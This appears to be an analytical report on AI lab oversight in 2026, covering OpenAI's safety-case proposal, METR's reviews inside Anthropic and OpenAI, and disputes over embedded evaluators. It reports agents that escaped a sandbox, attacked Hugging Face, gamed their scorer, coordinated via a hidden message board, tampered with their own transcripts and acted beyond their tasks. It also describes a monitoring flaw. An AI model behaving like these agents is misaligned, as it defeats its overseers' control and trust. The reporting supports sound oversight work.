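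The RL pause also protected OpenAI. Its agents had gained control of a research cluster and reached passwords and keys stored in the cloud, so continuing without repairs would have endangered its own research as well as other companies. The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI slowed one model and withheld the other based on what it found in testing, before either was known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

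### A safety case before further training

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a type of argument that safety-critical industries have long used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to AI development, including training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

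The proposed case has three technical parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- Alignment training: The lab checks its training tasks for flaws and penalises models that cheat, so that it doesn't reward bad behaviour by accident. It also tracks whether a model recognises that it is being tested and sets thresholds for blocking a run.
- Containment: The lab repeatedly has checkpoints from its frontier runs attack the sandboxes, and tests every service that a model could touch during training.
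- Monitoring: A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a member of staff and can pause the run automatically. The lab keeps agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

Several senior leaders would review a run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The executives responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would stop automatically.

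Under these rules, a training run would need approval to continue, and the people who wanted it would have to argue for it in a safety case. In July and September, training continued until someone found a serious enough reason to stop it. The veto would also change who can decide, because under the existing policy a safety group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already revising that policy.

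By 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It had also built a central "control room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Giving that order may take much longer. Under the August rules, the monitoring system aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

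It is uncertain whether a safety case would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The September guidelines cover RL training, but the attack happened during an evaluation. The behaviour had first appeared in training, so a review of those runs might have caught it if the team that saw the warning signs in May had passed them on. But OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped. A safety case written in June could have cited those tests as evidence that the sandbox was secure, and the reviewers might well have approved it.

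The guidelines would have applied to the September run. All the reviewers named so far work for OpenAI, and the company hasn't published a minimum standard of evidence for approving a run. In November it engaged outside assessors, but the guidelines don't give them a veto.

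## METR's three reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR worked inside frontier labs three times between March and October 2026. In March, one researcher tested part of the system Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents. In July and August, three investigators studied the agents that had attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers. From August to October, a team at Anthropic measured how quickly the company's research was speeding up. Both labs let METR in voluntarily.

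### March: one tester and part of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic runs systems that monitor the AI agents its staff use and restrict what the agents can reach. METR tested these systems by red-teaming, in which a tester plays the attacker and reports weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. According to METR's account, published on 26 March, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing a subset of the systems.

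According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised METR's post, Anthropic gave the tester, David Rein, substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and commented on the work throughout. Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none of them severely undermined Anthropic's major claims. Anthropic had described many of the systems in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so the exercise also partly checked that report.

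An evaluator who only queries a model through an API could not have produced this result. One person found several weaknesses in three weeks while looking at only part of the monitoring, which suggests that a longer search would have found more. The exercise can't measure how likely a misaligned agent would be to get past the monitors, because Rein had staff to answer his questions, which such an agent would lack, and the agent could make far more attempts.

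METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents inside the participating companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Drawing on the exercise, tests of models and information from the companies, it concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. The concern was reasonable, since in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

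### July and August: six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published what it thought an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also examine the cause, including whether particular RL runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. METR thought that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

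The investigation that began the next evening was of the narrower kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

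On the third visit, the investigators corrected at least one misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and they had thought it was a stage of a project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they might have missed the main organiser.

By the end, the reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. One of METR's questions was whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The reviewers could not test this because they could not query the model, and the transcripts showed only what had happened. When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it could rerun a model from various points in a transcript to see what the model did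 with clearer warnings.

OpenAI also set the scope. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, slightly longer than Fortune had reported, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators were not to examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. This ruled out most of METR's second area, the cause. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report on the attack before publication and didn't check its claims.

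### What the agents were doing

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a shared message board that one agent had set up, and roughly 700 of those later took part in the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received a task that was unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited.

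The agents on the board looked for a general way to fool the program that scored their work. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they kept looking. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents helped carry out, grew out of this search and was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the transcript check that the agents were trying to get round.

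The agents were stuck because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't excuse what they did next. Many joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. A lab that removes broken tasks from its tests will probably see less of this behaviour, but that won't change how a model responds to a task that is merely very hard.

The agents were also well organised. One of them issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents split up its assignments and passed parts on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this organiser. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to give the others information. A monitor that looks at one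 agent at a time could easily miss the purpose of such an experiment, because the benefit goes to a different agent.

### How far to trust the OpenAI findings

Three investigators worked for six days on 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read them all, each would have had to finish about 72 a day, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits for this, and they used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

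The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. The agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own work, and in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised some of what it did. All the tampering they saw was small in scale. The data also lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication. These problems matter little for the number of messages, which a simple program can count, but more for conclusions about motive, which depend on a person or an AI agent interpreting the reasoning correctly.

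OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of how long the transcripts were. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

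Beyond redactions, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they acknowledge knowing that a critical report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

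This admission makes the report more credible about the agents than about OpenAI. The investigators had little reason to soften their unflattering account of how the agents cheated. Their praise for OpenAI's openness warrants more caution, even though the company did volunteer extra time and data. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but any evaluator who depends on invitations will still feel it. In the United States, air-crash investigators have the legal authority to investigate without an airline's invitation.

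### August to October: how fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's third review looked at the pace of research. If AI models greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with three weeks for the March exercise and less than four for the investigation at OpenAI.

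The access was also much broader. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the agents had spent on them
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and uses its computing power
- the number of staff, and which of them were behind particular advances
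- internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents
- Anthropic's own analyses and documents on how much research AI does without help

This is only a summary, because Anthropic redacted the detailed version. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

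The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, but the estimate changes with the models and methods used.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
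|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |

METR suggests two explanations for why its figure is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The difference from the Haiku figure is easier to explain, because METR had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released.

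METR's main conclusion, a judgement based on these estimates, the interviews and the other internal data, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the team had some disagreements about this, and METR attributes the conclusion to most of the staff who worked on the project. METR also explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research usually brings diminishing returns, so a lab needs ever more effort just to keep the same pace.

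### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other factors unrelated to AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there are signs that AI will soon do more of it on its own.

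Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Large individual gains are therefore compatible with METR's estimate but don't confirm it.

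METR could be wrong in either direction. The index mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But some growth rates have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

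The forecast is even less certain. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current one. METR warns of a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, and thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling, whose size and cause are uncertain, is too little evidence to predict a date, though it strengthens the case for measuring the pace of progress regularly.

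### Why METR's figure differs from Anthropic's

In September, Anthropic stated that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace attributable to AI. This could be consistent with METR's finding that the pace has doubled, because METR's figure includes increases from all causes, while Anthropic's statement concerned only a lasting increase caused by AI. Under METR's central estimates, progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the upper end of METR's range, progress is three times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, its effect alone would be 2.6 times, which is more than the doubling Anthropic said it had not seen.

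METR objected more strongly to what Anthropic told the public in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's public view that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR had also read the private version of that Risk Report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

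Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would have thought the company was comfortably below that threshold, when its own staff considered it plausible that they had crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone with both versions of the report could have discovered this, and the redactions did not prevent METR from publishing it.

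The comparison also affected METR's view of the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also reviewed the section's February edition. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of that review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update described.

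### The redactions, and what a reader can check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets and denying rivals a roadmap. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he added that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

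The roadmap argument is strongest for information about methods and people. A rival that knew which changes had improved Anthropic's training the most could try those first, and one that knew who had made them could try to hire those people. The argument is weaker for information about results. A rival could learn from a growth rate that something worked, but not how to copy it, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the rate for its benchmark scores. Much of the evidence falls between these two kinds. A competitor might use the analysis of bottlenecks, which thezvi says Anthropic redacted, to decide which research to fund. But readers would also need that analysis most to judge whether progress will keep accelerating, and METR is unsure of its own conclusion on that question.

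Anthropic alone decided what to redact as commercially sensitive. Companies ordinarily keep such information secret, particularly two weeks before listing their shares, but doing so doesn't make anyone safer. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, but it had no one to appeal to who might separate the dangerous details from those that were only commercially valuable.

Readers can still repeat part of the report's calculation, because the scores of released models are public. But thezvi accepts that, apart from a jump with the Mythos models, one could argue from the public scores alone that the pace hasn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models, and readers have to trust both Anthropic's scores for those models and METR's handling of the scores. METR calls the three recent unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Once Anthropic releases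 them, outsiders could test them and compare the results, but Anthropic would first have to say which models they are, because METR understands that the company uses different codenames internally.

The published ranges also show how much the answer depends on METR's choices, and a table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. But outsiders can't check the 80% attributed to AI or the conclusion about bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

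McCandlish's reasons justify keeping the full report from competitors, but not from every other outsider. A government institute or a second evaluator could read all 100 pages under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether it agrees with METR. thezvi favours a tougher approach, having Congress subpoena the report. Either would test METR's judgement without publishing a roadmap, though a few more people would be able to leak the report.

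### What the reviews cost the labs

None of the three reviews seems to have taken much research time. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR in the autumn probably gave the most. METR believes they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, and they spent substantial time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on drafts. Even if both had done nothing else for all eleven weeks, their work would have come to less than half a person-year, plus the time for 15 interviews. Anthropic's spring security effort may have taken about 25 person-years. At OpenAI, the $400,000 in API credits was at most a tenth of what experts thought the company had spent on computing power for its own investigation.

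Anthropic was more worried about its secrets than OpenAI was. It gave METR much broader access and then removed much more from the report, while OpenAI limited its review to a narrow subject and had less to remove.

| | March, Anthropic | July–August, OpenAI | August–October, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents | Establish what the agents did and why | Measure how fast research is accelerating, and the cause |
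| People and time | One METR researcher for three weeks | Two people from METR and one from Redwood, six days over three visits | About 2.5 full-time METR staff for 11 weeks |
| Access | Substantial access to part of the systems, with help from staff | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts | Internal scores, training and staffing data, about 15 interviews |
| Missing or out of bounds | The rest of the systems | Queries to the model, causes in training, OpenAI's planned repairs | Some data and interview topics that Anthropic considered too sensitive |
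| Company's part in the report | Staff commented during the work | Redaction of non-public material; comments on emphasis and tone | Redaction of most of the key evidence |
| Main finding | Several unknown weaknesses, some since fixed | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to understand how the scorer worked | Models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 |
| Main limit | One tester, part of the systems | Unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis; concern about future invitations | Readers can't check most of the key evidence |

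## Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the dispute over their terms

METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI were temporary, with terms negotiated for each one. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whether or not other labs did the same. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and of the process that trains them. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

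Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors among a bank's employees. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. Resident examiners learn how an institution normally works, so they are more likely to notice when something changes.

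Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic admits the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank examiners is imperfect. A large bank can't choose its examiners or keep them out, whereas Anthropic chose and invited its evaluators. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but they can order a bank to fix problems. Embedded evaluators can't order Anthropic to do anything. Their main power is to publish, so the argument over terms was largely about who controls publication.

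### Accenture comes first

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days after the promise. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Faculty was to attack Anthropic's models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

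Accenture was an awkward choice of independent evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluations directly. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so a damaging report on Claude could make its own services harder to sell. A big customer has more reason to look for defects in what it buys than to publish them, since it can deal with them privately.

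Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but didn't exist yet, and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report". At the time, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could report.

### The accord, the letter and the October talks

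In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the companies involved. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but sets no rules for the reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the clause as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a lab could comply by hiring an auditor to read documents for a few weeks, without embedding anyone. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which is weaker than legally binding.

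Evaluators set out their minimum conditions that month in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that the signatories asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also published minimum conditions. Charnock and colleagues summarise these as requiring evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the lab or payments that depend on the result. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the condition about commercial ties.

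Amodei had written that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals.

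One of these people said the measures under discussion would also have lab employees watch the embedded teams as they worked and bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies commonly put such clauses in their contracts, but a supplier's work, unlike an evaluator's, isn't usually meant to inform the public.

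Anthropic replied that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which stops short of a denial. The company said it had made clear in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models operate. Both accounts could be true if the sources were describing talks with new firms or an earlier position. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

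Watching the evaluators would do more harm than it might seem to, because staff are less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. The day before its agreement with Anthropic became public, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. The ban on simultaneous work could be a minor or a serious restriction, depending on its scope. If it applies to individuals, an organisation like METR can send different people to each lab. If it applies to whole organisations, few qualified evaluators would be left for the other labs, and nobody could compare labs from the inside.

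### What METR received

Anthropic announced the agreement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

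METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. METR had weaker rights in the spring, when the companies in its Frontier Risk Report could redact any non-public information and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

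METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers:

- Lowest: Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report on these terms.
- Middle: Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly.
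- Highest: Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic had presented as its first embedded evaluator, therefore didn't yet have the access that defines one. Infobae reports that Anthropic said outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, isn't free to publish, which conflicts with Anthropic's own standards, though the company said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

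It is also unclear how narrow the redaction categories are. UA.News and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* give customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as examples. But Reuters and Infobae say METR can't see any of the three, so if these were the only categories, Anthropic would have almost nothing left to redact. Amodei's September proposal allowed wider redactions. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a lab could also remove commercially sensitive information, information belonging to third parties and information that would endanger security, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

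"Commercially sensitive" could cover much of what an evaluator learns about a lab. METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research appeared on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, and METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in it. That project began in August, so it may have run under older terms. If so, we can learn little from it about how the new terms will work. If the October terms applied, they allowed much broader redaction than Anthropic described.

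### Seven questions about the design

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with what is publicly known about METR's agreement.

| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR's arrangement at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three as a minimum | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices; no detailed list reported |
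| How do they gather information? | Internal systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable staff, and reasons for any refusal | Access roughly equal to that of risk assessment teams, with three exclusions |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously | "Ongoing", in Amodei's promise; no minimum term reported |
| When do they carry out reviews? | At the lab's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | METR can report on incidents; no agreed triggers reported |
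| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand | Access and redaction rules agreed; METR takes no payment; no legal protection reported |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of a review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | METR publishes without a veto and may dispute redactions; no schedule reported |
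| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, the government | A senior safety employee, then the board or a similar body, and later the government | No procedure reported |

Anthropic comes closest to the recommendations on access. Charnock and colleagues recount an example from METR's March review that shows why access to live systems matters. METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Documents might have accurately described how the monitoring was meant to work, but only a test of the real system would have revealed the gap.

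Continuous access also avoids a problem with visits scheduled by the lab, which may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Fixed visits let both sides plan their time, but evaluators may abandon an unexpected lead because they are about to leave. A permanent team can follow the lead and later check whether the lab fixed the problem. It also sees ordinary working days, so there is less need for surprise inspections.

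Evaluators who stay for years may come to see things as their hosts do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having colleagues who aren't embedded periodically review their findings. Boero reports that the six evaluators at Anthropic are walled off from METR's other staff. This protects Anthropic's secrets but could make such reviews difficult. Secrecy had already limited internal checking in March, when METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report but showed some of its own employees only a redacted version.

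The most important gap is the lack of any reported procedure for serious problems. If METR found that a monitor didn't work and Anthropic declined to repair it, publishing the details could help an attacker, and Anthropic might be entitled to redact them. Charnock and colleagues would have METR go first to a senior employee, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with the government added once the system matures. Anthropic has sometimes acted quickly without such a procedure. It took less than 24 hours to fix a bug METR found that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored. But a formal procedure is most useful for findings that are burdensome to act on, such as one that would delay a release.

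A reporting schedule would also help. METR can apparently publish when it chooses, but without a schedule, readers can't tell whether a long silence means METR found nothing, hasn't finished or is arguing with Anthropic over redactions. Quarterly reports would match the default interval for the summaries that labs send California under SB 53.

### Are evaluators safer inside the building?

METR's experience in 2026 supports Charnock and colleagues' argument that labs can give deep access more safely on their own premises than over the internet. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys, which worked only for public models, and later systematically probed its internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much worse. If evaluators keep their work on such models on Anthropic's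 laptops and network, an attacker who breaks into METR's systems shouldn't find it there.

Other fields let outsiders inspect confidential material without taking copies. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, and someone logs each inspection. When the European Central Bank sends inspectors to a bank, the bank gives them a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs could screen material before it leaves the building, or have a lawyer review an evaluator's notes. Such rules need limits, because a lab could use its control over the notes to restrict what the evaluator can prove.

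These precautions, such as rules about laptops, help protect files, but they can't stop an evaluator from remembering an overheard conversation about a new training method. Onsite work therefore probably reduces the risk to model weights but increases the risk to algorithmic secrets. Whether onsite work is safer overall depends on which secrets the lab most needs to protect and what the evaluator would see when working remotely.

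Cooling-off periods are meant to stop evaluators from taking what they remember to a new employer. An American law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. That rule mainly prevents an examiner from going easy on a future employer. The labs mainly fear that an evaluator will join a competitor, so they would need a rule that covers rivals too. Charnock and colleagues recognise that this would make evaluators harder to recruit. A ban on joining any rival lab would rule out many of the best-paid jobs for someone who specialises in frontier AI, and an evaluator who can't take those jobs will expect compensation.

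The demands on staff time are easier to manage. A lab has to vet evaluators, set up their laptops, answer their questions and perhaps supervise them. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work unless the lab labels the evaluators' traffic. Charnock and colleagues note that much of the preparation is the same as for a new employee, and suggest standard contracts and one staff member to coordinate each assessment. They expect the relative burden to be greater for evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and each may have to take people off research or pre-release tests. They conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but they haven't measured either.

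A lab also takes a legal risk. Courts can order outsiders to hand over what they know, and a federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Shareholders in a publicly traded lab might sue after an incident that lowered its share price, and ask for the evaluators' unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to warn the lab of such demands and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also want the lab to promise not to sue evaluators for honest testing within the agreed limits.

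### The lab chooses its examiner, and may pay it

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A lab that decides who gets access can put pressure on evaluators without threatening them. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics compare private evaluators to accounting firms with conflicts of interest, and think only state regulation would be adequate.

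METR's funding answers part of this criticism. METR states in its *Featured Research* that it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, and Tom's Hardware reports that its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In the six months to mid-August, METR raised commitments of around $71 million. The roughly $400,000 of free credits it used with Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of that. METR could pay for the credits itself, but it couldn't pay to regain access to Anthropic.

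Commercial funding is likely to be much larger. Anthropic and Accenture's plans come to at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. If they follow through, much of the new capacity for embedded evaluation will depend on money from a lab and one of its major customers. Accenture is probably large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it would still have a business relationship to protect.

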